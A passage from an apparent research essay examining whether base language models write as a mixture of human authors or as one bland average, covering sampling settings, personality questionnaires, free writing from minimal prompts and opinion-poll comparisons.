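The argument from the loss assumes a model that has reached the minimum loss, and real models only approach it. In the two-author example, a model that can't use the earlier words to identify the author does best by predicting 0.26 every time, so it writes exactly like the blended author. Limited capacity can therefore produce averaging even though a mixture has a lower loss. The tiny transformers that gave too little weight to a second clue had a milder form of this problem. A model with the same fault would give too much weight to authors who no longer fit the text.

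Andreas gives an example of a version of GPT-3 failing to keep an author's beliefs consistent. It wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that the mother always made it for them as a child. Each sentence is plausible alone, but no sane author would believe both. The model had already been through some post-training, so the example can't show which stage of training caused the fault.

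A model is especially likely to blend rare authors with the rest. In the two-author example, being able to identify the author lowers a model's loss by up to 0.25 per word. If only one writer in a thousand were a ranter, that reduction would fall to about 0.002, and a model with limited capacity could reduce its loss more by learning something else. This counts against the salient-authors hypothesis, since a writer can be striking but too rare to be worth modelling separately.

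*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a simplified mixture of sources and predicts that a model with little training data does best by estimating a source's habits from the text in front of it, but that with more data it does better to specialise in the particular sources it has seen. By extension, a model might learn the style of a particular columnist with thousands of articles online, but it would have to guess the style of someone with three forum posts from a few lines of text.

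A model imitating one author can also mistakenly include knowledge it learned from others. Kang and colleagues report that base models reproduce many typical human mistakes but usually make them less often than people do. A model writing as a confused student has also trained on textbooks, and it has trouble leaving out what the student wouldn't know, even when it gets the tone right.

Even a perfect predictor has to average when the context doesn't identify the writer. Kang and colleagues point out that a few demographic traits fit many people, so two continuations of the same description may contradict each other without either being an error. Each follows a different person who fits the description. At the start of a text in the two-author example, the correct probability for "disaster" is 0.26, although neither author uses the word at that rate. The averaging affects only the prediction.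 As the model samples more words, the text becomes recognizable as one author's, provided that the model samples words in proportion to their probabilities.

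## How sampling settings favour typical text

A trained model supplies only probabilities, and a separate rule, the sampler, turns them into text. The simplest rule is pure sampling, which draws each token in proportion to its probability. In the two-author example, pure sampling starts 26% of texts with "disaster" and, over many texts, reproduces the mix of calm authors and ranters that the model learned.

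Most people who use language models don't use pure sampling. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) points out that the most common methods make the output less varied than the model's own distribution. These methods do so by favouring likely tokens, which can make a model look blander than its training made it.

### Temperature, greedy decoding and top-p

Temperature changes the raw scores before the model converts them into probabilities. If u_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability becomes:

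p_i(T) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the chance that a text starts with "disaster" is:

0.26² / (0.26² + 0.74²) = 0.11

Ten-word texts that use "disaster" eight or more times, which nearly always come from ranters, fall from 19% of the output to 9%.

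Greedy decoding, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature towards 0, always picks the most probable token. In the example, the first word is "fine". That makes a calm author even more likely, so every later word is "fine" too. Greedy decoding never produces a rant, although a fifth of the authors rant. It doesn't produce a normal calm text either, because calm authors use "disaster" for one word in ten.

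Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, removes the least likely tokens altogether. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Suppose five tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and p is 0.9. The sampler adds the probabilities, largest first, until the total reaches at least 0.9. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, so it keeps three tokens and drops two. It then divides the remaining probabilities by 0.95, which gives about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16, and draws one token.

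The table applies these rules to the two authors.

| Setting | First word is "disaster" | Second is "disaster", if the first was | Both words are "disaster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 26% | 65% | 17% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 18% | 71% | 13% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 11% | 78% | 9% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 26% | 65% | 17% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Temperature 2 | 37% | 58% | 22% |

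A low temperature makes a rant less likely to start but more likely to continue. If the prompt already contains the first "disaster", greedy decoding produces nothing but "disaster" after it. Low temperatures favour whatever is likely in the context, which is only sometimes the milder option.

Top-p has a sharper threshold. With p at 0.9 it changes nothing here, because "fine" covers only 74% of the probability. With p at 0.7, only "fine" can be sampled. Temperature and top-p can also combine. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that several widely used programs apply temperature first and truncate afterwards. At temperature 0.4, the probability of "fine" rises to 93%, so top-p 0.9 then removes "disaster", which neither setting would do alone.

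At temperatures above 1, the ranters become less consistent, so more of the texts that open with "disaster" go on to say "fine". The ranters therefore gain less influence than the first column of the table suggests. With a real vocabulary, much of the extra probability goes to tokens that no author would have used. In tests of ten instruction-tuned models, Roush and colleagues found that top-p 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2, where the output was incoherent from the first paragraph. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found with survey answers that a high temperature does not reliably restore spread that a model has lost.

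### Why the likeliest text is unusual

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. In ten tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.6%. Any particular sequence with six heads has a probability of only 0.12%, but there are 210 such sequences, so six heads come up 25% of the time. Two thirds of the time, there are five to seven heads. Heads is a sensible guess for each toss, but guessing heads every time predicts a sequence that almost never happens.

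Text has the same property on a much larger scale. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific paper for which there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, so each has a tiny probability. If one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten useless texts, such as a blank page, each useless text is far more probable than any single good abstract. A perfectly trained model's mode, its single most probable output, would then be a useless text, but sampling from the model would produce one only once in a trillion tries.

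Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the exact mode, or most probable output, of the base model LLaMA-7B on 1,000 prompts. For 70.7% of them, the mode was empty. The prompts with a non-empty mode mostly asked for a fact with a single answer. Greedy decoding doesn't usually find the exact mode, because it chooses one token at a time without comparing whole texts, but it often goes wrong in a similar way.

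Holtzman and colleagues showed that favouring typical text can make a model's output severely repetitive. They gave GPT-2 Large, an early base model from OpenAI, the opening words of 5,000 web documents and let it continue each one for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Repetitive texts | Perplexity |
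|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable each text was to the model. Greedy text was almost completely predictable, while people regularly used words to which the model gave a low probability. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. The model also gave a phrase a higher probability each time it repeated, so a loop became more likely to continue the longer it ran.

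Pure sampling avoided loops, but the text it produced was often incoherent and had much higher perplexity than human text. GPT-2 gave too much total probability to tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, which top-p was designed to remove. Truncation therefore corrects a fault in the model as well as reducing variety. The fault seems smaller in recent base models, since the ones Kang and colleagues tested predicted human text nearly as well as their own output.

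Repetition loops still occur in models newer than GPT-2. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that greedy decoding with the 2025 model Qwen3-8B produced text in which 36% of four-token sequences were repeats. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains why some samplers can't escape a loop. Pure sampling always leaves some chance of breaking out, but top-p sampling at 0.9 removes every alternative once each token in the loop has a probability of at least 0.9. If the sampler first applies a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 0.82 is enough.

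Loops are much rarer at ordinary settings. Chen and Wang found them in none of the prose that Qwen3-4B wrote under default settings and in 7% of the prose from Llama-3.1-8B, but in 21% and 16% of the models' structured output, such as lists and records. Roush and colleagues note that the second half of a very long text from a smaller model often turns into loops. When they forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction at temperature 1, a judge model scored the openings at about 5 out of 10 and the endings at about 2.5. Both studies used instruction-tuned models, so they are only indirect evidence about base models. They suggest that a recent base model would still loop under greedy decoding, but that loops explain little of the blandness in a short sampled text.

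### When a majority vote helps

Favouring the most likely option can also remove errors. Yoshida and colleagues describe a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A perfect model of these stories would make ten mistakes per story on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 would have none. But each word is more likely to be right than wrong, so the most probable story has no mistakes.

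Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea with chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in games from Lichess, an online chess server. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy, the first two models both played at a rating of around 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence. The third model didn't exceed the 1500 limit of its training data.

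Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% make twelve different mistakes, with 5% choosing each. A model that matches these players finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 84% at temperature 0.5 and every time under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature favours the most common move, which many real players chose, rather than averaging the moves.

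The improvement has to come from the sampler in Zhang and colleagues' setting. They assume that all k players face the same positions and contribute equally, so a perfectly trained model gives move y in position x the average of the players' probabilities:

f(y | x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y | x)

At temperature 1, the model's expected score is then the average of the players' scores, so it can't exceed the best player's. At a low enough temperature, the model outscores the best player if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most likely move.

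Voting therefore fails when players share a mistake. If 45% choose the same bad move and 40% find the best one, greedy decoding picks the bad move every time. The players also need to be varied enough for their mistakes to cancel out. In common positions, the games of players rated up to 1500 had less varied moves than the games of weaker players, which may be why the third model gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500 and 2000 players.

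Even where voting worked, it improved most moves only slightly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in a few. The model chose the best move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Low temperatures also improved language models' answers to reading comprehension questions. Zhang and colleagues stress that the method removes errors but is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond its human sources.

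Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea from chess moves to written facts. They created 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A version of GPT-2 trained on the experts' paragraphs answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but only close to 20% at temperature 1.

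Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also studied experts who write more often about what they know. The right answer can then become common even if most people would get it wrong, because most of those people don't write about the subject. This gain depends on who writes about what, not on the sampler, and it could be reversed if many confident amateurs wrote about the subject too.

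Sampling at low temperature works like a vote, because it favours the most common choices. This is easiest to justify where one answer is correct. It suppresses rare chess blunders, which are errors, but it also suppresses unusual political opinions and prose styles, which may be just what their authors intended.

### How much blandness decoding adds

The toy example has only one choice of voice and gives the model no context, so it probably exaggerates the effect of temperature on real text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of human texts and compared the models' continuations with the original ones. They scored features of style such as how narrative, informational or persuasive a text was. The models included two base models, davinci-002 and Llama 3.1 405B. They ran most of the models at temperatures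 of both 0 and 1 and found that temperature had no systematic effect on style.

A 500-word prompt usually reveals what kind of author is writing, so the most likely continuation should already be in roughly the right voice. Temperature would matter more after a three-word prompt. Milička and colleagues also measured average style, which can stay the same even when repeated continuations of one text become identical. They had to exclude some models at temperature 0 in Czech because these repeated one sentence or paragraph indefinitely.

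Another small effect comes from *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), which used stories by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Women made up 78.6% of the protagonists at temperature 1, 80.5% at temperature 0.5 with top-p 0.9, and 81.7% under greedy decoding. If each story had involved the same single choice between a man and a woman, temperature 0.5 would have raised the share to 93% and greedy decoding to 100%. Most prompts probably already led strongly towards one gender, so the sampler had little to amplify. This model was post-trained, and a base model might change more because it has more variety to lose.

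A lower temperature doesn't always produce a calmer character. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave a personality questionnaire to six chat models at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. Scores for neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, were higher at lower temperatures (r = −0.59), while scores for extraversion were higher at higher temperatures (r = 0.50). The evidence is weak because each model answered each question only once per temperature, and the analysis pooled all six models. But if a model's most likely answer to a question is "agree strongly", a low temperature will make the model choose it more often.

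Decoding alone can remove almost all of a base model's variety or none of it, depending on the settings. Greedy decoding gives one text per prompt, even if many different authors could have written the prompt. Moderate settings make rarer styles less common, most of all when the prompt is short and could have come from many authors. Pure sampling at temperature 1 adds no blandness, so if the output is still too uniform, the cause must be the model or the prompt.

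## Personality tests and free writing by base models

Sampling a base model at temperature 1 shows what it has learned, so its answers should show whether it writes as one mild author or as many different ones. Several groups have tested this with personality questionnaires, most of which measure the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to compare people. These are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety).

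If a base model writes like an average of all its authors, its personality scores should be middling and hardly vary. If it writes like a different author each time, its scores should vary as much as people's do but stay consistent within one text. If salient authors have an outsized influence, the scores should shift towards whatever traits make writers stand out, perhaps low agreeableness or high neuroticism.

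### Giving a questionnaire to a text predictor

A person taking a personality test rates statements like "I am the life of the party", usually from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Some statements are scored in reverse. Agreeing with "I don't like to draw attention to myself" indicates low extraversion, so a 5 counts as a 1. The trait score is the total or average of the ratings.

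A base model may continue the list of statements instead of rating them, so researchers write prompts in which the next word has to be the answer. Caron and Srivastava (2023), in *Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models*, reworded 50 statements as sentences with a gap, such as "I am {blank} the life of the party". They took the most probable of "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always" as the model's answer and scored it from 1 to 5. They tested BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, and the smallest version of GPT-2. The table shows the models' scores as percentiles among the scores of about a million people.

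| Trait | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 42 | 54 |
| Agreeableness | 39 | 25 |
| Conscientiousness | 54 | 73 |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 60 | 71 |
| Openness | 24 | 39 |

Caron and Srivastava concluded that the training text reflected the personalities of the population to some extent. But both models scored closer to the median than most people do. If the five traits were independent, only about 4% of people would score within 26 percentile points of the median on all five, as both models did. Averaging over many writers would produce scores like these, and so would answers that depended little on the questions. The researchers also warn that a model may choose one of the five adverbs because it is more common in the training text.

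Their experiments with added context are more informative. They put a statement such as "I am never the life of the party" before each question about extraversion, and checked whether the score moved in the expected direction. The average correlation between the expected and actual changes was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2. These correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.40 when they excluded answers to the same statement they had added. Some failures may come from double negatives like "I never don't like to draw attention to myself". When the context was a real person's description of themselves, the correlation between the model's scores and that person's scores was as high as 0.48. A mixture of authors should behave this way, because one statement is evidence about who is writing and therefore about the other answers.

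### Reliability

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, tested whether personality scores measured anything in 18 models, six of them base models. They used two questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44. Each statement followed a short description of a person, such as someone who likes remodelling homes. They combined 50 descriptions with five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the rating scale, and treated the resulting 1,250 versions of each questionnaire as separate respondents.

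They measured reliability mainly with Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether the answers about one trait rise and fall together:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σ σᵢ² / σ²)

Here k is the number of statements, σᵢ² is how much the answers to statement i vary between respondents, and σ² is how much the total score varies. If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If they are perfectly correlated and vary equally, alpha is 1. Serapio-García and colleagues regard 0.7 as acceptable.

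The table gives the lowest and highest alpha for any trait on the longer questionnaire. The last column is the average correlation between a model's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires.

| Model | Type | Cronbach's alpha | Agreement between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 |
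| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 |

By these standards, none of the base models had a measurable personality. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was no more reliable than the 7-billion-parameter one. On the shorter test, for each trait, PaLM's scores at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were identical, so at least half of the 1,250 versions produced the same score.

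PaLM's negative alphas suggest agreement bias, a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. If some versions of the prompt make a model agree more with everything, its scores rise on ordinary items and fall on reversed ones, and the changes cancel out in the total. Alpha then falls below 0 even though the answers are closely linked. Another reliability measure, McDonald's omega, was above 0.99 for PaLM, which fits this explanation because it indicates that the answers were strongly linked. Both measures were low for the Llama 2 base models, so their answers looked more like noise.

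### What an average score can hide

Low reliability doesn't show that a base model lacks coherent characters. For example, a test of extraversion might have ten statements, five of them reversed. Half of the authors in a corpus might be extreme extraverts who would score 5, and the other half extreme introverts who would score 1. The table compares a perfect model of these authors with some other ways of answering.

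| How the answers arise | Mean score | Standard deviation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme authors, with the whole test in one text | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Extreme authors, with each statement in a separate prompt | 3 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Random ratings | 3 | 0.45 | 0 |
| One moderate author who always answers 3 | 3 | 0 | Undefined |
| Strong agreement with every statement | 3 | 0 | Undefined |

All five have the same average score, although the corpus contains no moderate authors. When the whole test is in one text, the first answer establishes the author, and the model gives the remaining answers as that author. If each statement gets its own prompt, the model in effect draws a new author every time, so it may answer one statement as an extravert and the next as an introvert. The resulting answers are hard to distinguish from random ratings.

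Serapio-García and colleagues used separate prompts to prevent one answer from influencing the next, and their descriptions contained few clues to personality. Even a perfect mixture of consistent authors would therefore have an alpha near 0. Because Llama 2's alphas were low, we can't treat its score as a trait of the model, but we also can't tell whether its answers came from such a mixture or were noise. The tuned models apparently built a character from the same descriptions that was definite enough to shift all their answers together.

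Another problem is that both of these early studies took the most probable answer, which has the same effect as greedy decoding. If 55% of the imagined authors were extraverts, the most probable answer to every statement would be the extravert's, and the model would score 5 even though their average would be 3.2. A base model can therefore look extreme because of a small majority in its training data, or look constant because the most probable answer never changes.

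Percentiles can also mislead, because they compare one individual with others. The mean of a million writers will be near the middle on every trait, which is true of few actual people. To find out whether a base model has learned the spread of human personality, researchers would have to sample many complete questionnaires, each written as one text, and compare the distribution of scores with the distribution among people.

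### Base models and their tuned versions

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families and had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They took the 44-statement Big Five test and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behavior in pursuit of a goal. The prompt for the base models ended with "My rating is" so that they would continue with a number from 1 to 5. Each model answered each statement 27 times, three times for every combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

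The tuned models were more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Han and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a set of scores came from a tuned model. The coefficient for openness was 1.48, which means that each extra standard deviation of openness multiplied those odds by about 4.4. They misread this as the tuned models being about 1.5 standard deviations more open, but the coefficient doesn't measure the gap between the two groups.

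The base models' scores varied more from run to run than the tuned models' scores, and the difference was significant for every trait except agreeableness. The paper reports in one place that tuning reduced variability in the Big Five by 40%, and in another, using the median absolute deviation, that the reduction was 60% to 66%. A model that reflects a mixture of authors should vary between runs, so this instability is not necessarily a defect, but random answers would vary too.

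In the base models, as in people, higher conscientiousness and agreeableness went with higher self-regulation, which suggests that the models' answers weren't pure noise. Openness and neuroticism are also linked to self-regulation in people, but they were reliably linked to it only in the tuned models. Han and colleagues pooled the six models, however, so these links may reflect differences between models rather than a consistent character within each.

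Questions about specific situations might work better than self-descriptions. Lee, Lim and colleagues created TRAIT in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024). It has 8,000 multiple-choice questions covering the Big Five and three "dark" traits (manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy). One question is what someone should do if they walk to clear their mind but find that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. Each question has four options, two that suit a person high in the trait and two that suit a person low in it, so choosing at random gives a score of about 50 out of 100.

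Four base models averaged 81.7 for conscientiousness, 66.7 for agreeableness and 27.0 for the dark traits. These scores differ from those of random answering, and they don't look like those of dramatic or hostile authors. But when a question asks for advice, a model may give the sensible answer a high probability without representing a conscientious author. The five tuned models scored higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness and only 9.3 on the dark traits, but they included GPT-4 and Claude, whose base versions were not among the four tested.

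Lee, Lim and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B before tuning, after SFT, and after subsequent DPO. SFT raised its agreeableness by 22.9 points and lowered its dark traits by an average of 41 points, a reported drop of 81%. The base model must therefore have started at about 50 on the dark traits, the score that random answers would give. If so, the other three base models averaged about 19. Llama 2's large fall could mean that it was more villainous before tuning or that it was unable to answer the questions, and the second explanation is at least as plausible. DPO changed no trait by more than 2.7 points.

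The studies also disagree about what tuning does to some traits, which would be surprising if the tests were measuring the same thing.

| Trait | Serapio-García and colleagues | Han and colleagues | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Neuroticism | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Conscientiousness | Higher | No clear change | Higher |
| Openness | Higher | Higher | Lower |
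| Extraversion | Higher | No clear change | Lower |

The first column describes Llama 2 and Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. The only consistent result across the tests is that tuning makes models more agreeable and less neurotic, both of which suit an assistant.

### Option order, wording and behavior

Lee, Lim and colleagues also measured how often irrelevant changes to a test altered the answers of eight tuned models. On the 44-statement Big Five test, listing the options in reverse order changed 62% of the answers, and rewording the questions changed 23%. For the Big Five part of TRAIT, the figures were 34% and 25%. They didn't run these checks on base models, which have had less training in answering such questions and may well be more sensitive to such changes.

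TRAIT presents each question's options in two orders and averages the probabilities. This removes the direct advantage of the letter the model prefers, but it also moves the score towards 50. A model that always chose A would pick a high-trait option in one order and a low-trait option in the other, and so score 50. If half of a model's answers depended only on position and the rest came from authors who would score 80, its measured score would be 65. Middling scores can therefore come from this correction as well as from moderate authors.

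*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how pretraining data affects later behavior, scores the answers differently. It gives TRAIT to base models in six prompt formats and counts only the most probable letter. Suppose a model gives 40% to one of a question's two high-trait options and 20% to each of the other three options. Adding the high-trait probabilities gives a score of 60 for that question, while counting only the top letter gives 100. Scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the test and the model are the same.

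Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose measuring personality from a model's internal activity instead. They compute a persona vector from prompts that make the model show a trait strongly or avoid it, then measure how far along that vector the model's state lies under a neutral prompt. If the two extremes score 90 and 10 and the neutral state lies 40% of the way up from the lower one, the model's score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42. Ma and colleagues tested this on tuned models and found it more stable than questionnaires. For a base model, though, it would have the same limitation, since the same average internal state could result whether the model represents one moderate author or an even mix of extreme ones.

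A reliable questionnaire score might still be a poor predictor of what a model does. Han and colleagues gave 12 tuned models tasks from psychology experiments. In one, the model was told that a bad card would end the game and chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then got the same dilemma with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of all its links in the human direction.

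Telling tuned models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness but had no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. Base models were not tested this way. But tuned models' self-reports rarely predicted their behavior, even though they were steadier than those of base models, so a base model's score is poor evidence of how it would write a story or an argument.

### Free writing from near-empty prompts

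Few people on the web write by filling in rating scales, so it may be more natural to let a model write freely and see who seems to be writing. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) used 36 openings with no topic, including "Actually,", "Let's think step by step." and a single question mark. They left out the markers that normally separate the turns in a chat, and collected 256,000 texts from 16 models at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9.

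All 16 are chat or reasoning models rather than base models, so the study shows what post-trained models write outside their usual chat format. Their texts covered a wide range of topics, 123 of which had at least 50 texts each. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models wrote most often about literature (9.1%), followed by psychology and philosophy. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion more often than the others did, and Qwen's often produced multiple-choice exam questions. A simple classifier could identify the model family from a single text 80.4% of the time.

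Kwon and Zou suggest that this kind of writing reflects the distribution a model acquired in training. That includes post-training, which probably explains much of GPT-OSS's tendency to write about mathematics and code. Dedicated code and mathematics sources made up only about a tenth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-OSS's training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

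The 6.8% of texts that became repetitive showed more direct traces of post-training. Over a quarter of the repetitive texts from GPT-OSS and Qwen contained polite phrases such as "feel free to" or "let me know". One from DeepSeek repeated a conversation between a human and GPT.

The chat format also reduced variety. When asked in that format for a metaphor about time, 14 models mostly described it as a river or a weaver. Without the format, they also called time a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Part of a chat model's sameness can therefore be reversed by changing the prompt.

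Even a near-empty prompt contains clues about its author. Openings like "This article presents" led to more text about medicine and biology, while punctuation marks and words like "Actually," led more often to mathematics and programming. We can't tell from any single opening which subject a model would write about by default, because different groups of writers use different openings.

Gao and colleagues came closer to testing true base models with their unprompted texts, but they scored the texts only for toxicity. They didn't compare them with the corpus, which would be necessary to test the salient-authors hypothesis.

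### Continuing other people's texts

A longer opening tests whether a model can continue in a particular author's style. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) describes the collection of machine-written texts used for the style benchmark discussed in the section on sampling. The openings come from 500 samples of British English in many genres, all written by 2021 and so probably free of chatbot text. The rest of each sample, about 1,500 words, served as the human text for comparison.

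The collection includes both the base and the tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, so researchers can compare a person, a base model and its assistant version from the same starting point.

However, the base models received only the opening text, while the chat models were also told to continue "in the same manner and style" and to write at least 5,000 words. Without such instructions, the chat models tended to analyse or summarise the text, or answer questions in it. Matching the original style would therefore show that a chat model could imitate an author on request, but would reveal little about its default voice. If it still sounded like an assistant after being given 500 words of someone else's prose and told to copy the style, that would be strong evidence that tuning had influenced its writing.

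Comparisons of average style also don't show how much a model's texts vary, because a model could match the human average while making every text equally formal. Kang and colleagues' MAUVE scores are more useful here because they compare whole collections of text. A model that always wrote in the same bland voice would be unlikely to get the near-perfect scores their base models did, even if that voice matched the human average exactly.

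## Whose opinions base models express, and how widely they spread

Pollsters ask a representative sample of people the same question and record each person's age, income and politics. Researchers can ask a model that question too, and see whether its answers vary as much as the public's and which part of the public they resemble. A model that averaged the writers in its training data would give nearly the same moderate answer every time, while the answers of a model that imitated a mixture of them would split roughly as the writers' own opinions do.

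### A test built from opinion polls

Much of this research uses a method from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from abortion to automation, from Pew Research polls of the American public. They showed each model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next token. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and treated the result as the model's distribution of opinion. The early personality tests, by contrast, kept only the most probable answer.

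To compare a model with people, they used the Wasserstein distance. This is the least probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves along the scale. For a question with N ordered options, the score is:

score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0 means that all the people are at one end of the scale and all the model's probability is at the other.

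Santurkar and colleagues tested four base models and five models tuned with human feedback. All nine came from OpenAI or AI21 Labs and have long been superseded. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, one of the company's feedback-tuned models.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
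| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models expressed opinions closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. Those groups resemble the workers OpenAI reported hiring to rate answers for an earlier model, though the company hasn't said who rated answers for these models. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models.

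None of the nine models matched the public well. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the polls resembled the whole population more closely than any model did. The base models' leanings also varied by topic. The group a base model matched best overall was its best match on only 56% to 62% of topics.

On most questions, the tuned model text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to one option, such as approving of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues found that it had converged on the most common answers among liberals and moderates and no longer reflected the disagreement within those groups.

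The scores need careful interpretation because a model can raise its score by spreading its answers more evenly. If people divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, a model that gives every option 25% regardless of the question scores 0.83, while one that correctly picks the most popular answer and gives it 100% scores only 0.67. Some of davinci's lead over text-davinci-003 could therefore come from flatter answers. OpenAI's smallest base model, ada, scored higher than davinci for every group in the table, which is hard to explain by ada having learned more about Americans.

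As in the personality tests, the order and lettering of the options can affect the answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that every model it tested favoured particular letters and positions on most survey questions, and that small models especially tended to favour the letter A. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in other orders and reached the same conclusions, so this bias probably doesn't explain the difference they found between base and tuned models.

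### Whose ratings newer models match

A more recent study, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were, all on five-point scales. The study compared the models' probabilities with 43,402 ratings from 971 people, using the same kind of score as the polling study.

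The ratings of one Reddit comment show why the researchers compared whole distributions. Four men all gave it the second-lowest or middle rating. Of four women, two chose the lowest rating, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average, so comparing averages would miss the difference.

When the prompt did not describe the rater, every base model's ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Base models were on average 0.089 further from Black raters than from White raters, equivalent to moving more than a third of the probability by one point on the scale. The average difference for tuned models was 0.047. All 23 models were closest to raters with a college degree, and none was clearly closer to men or to women. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, those in their sixties, while most tuned models were closest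 to the youngest, aged 18 to 24.

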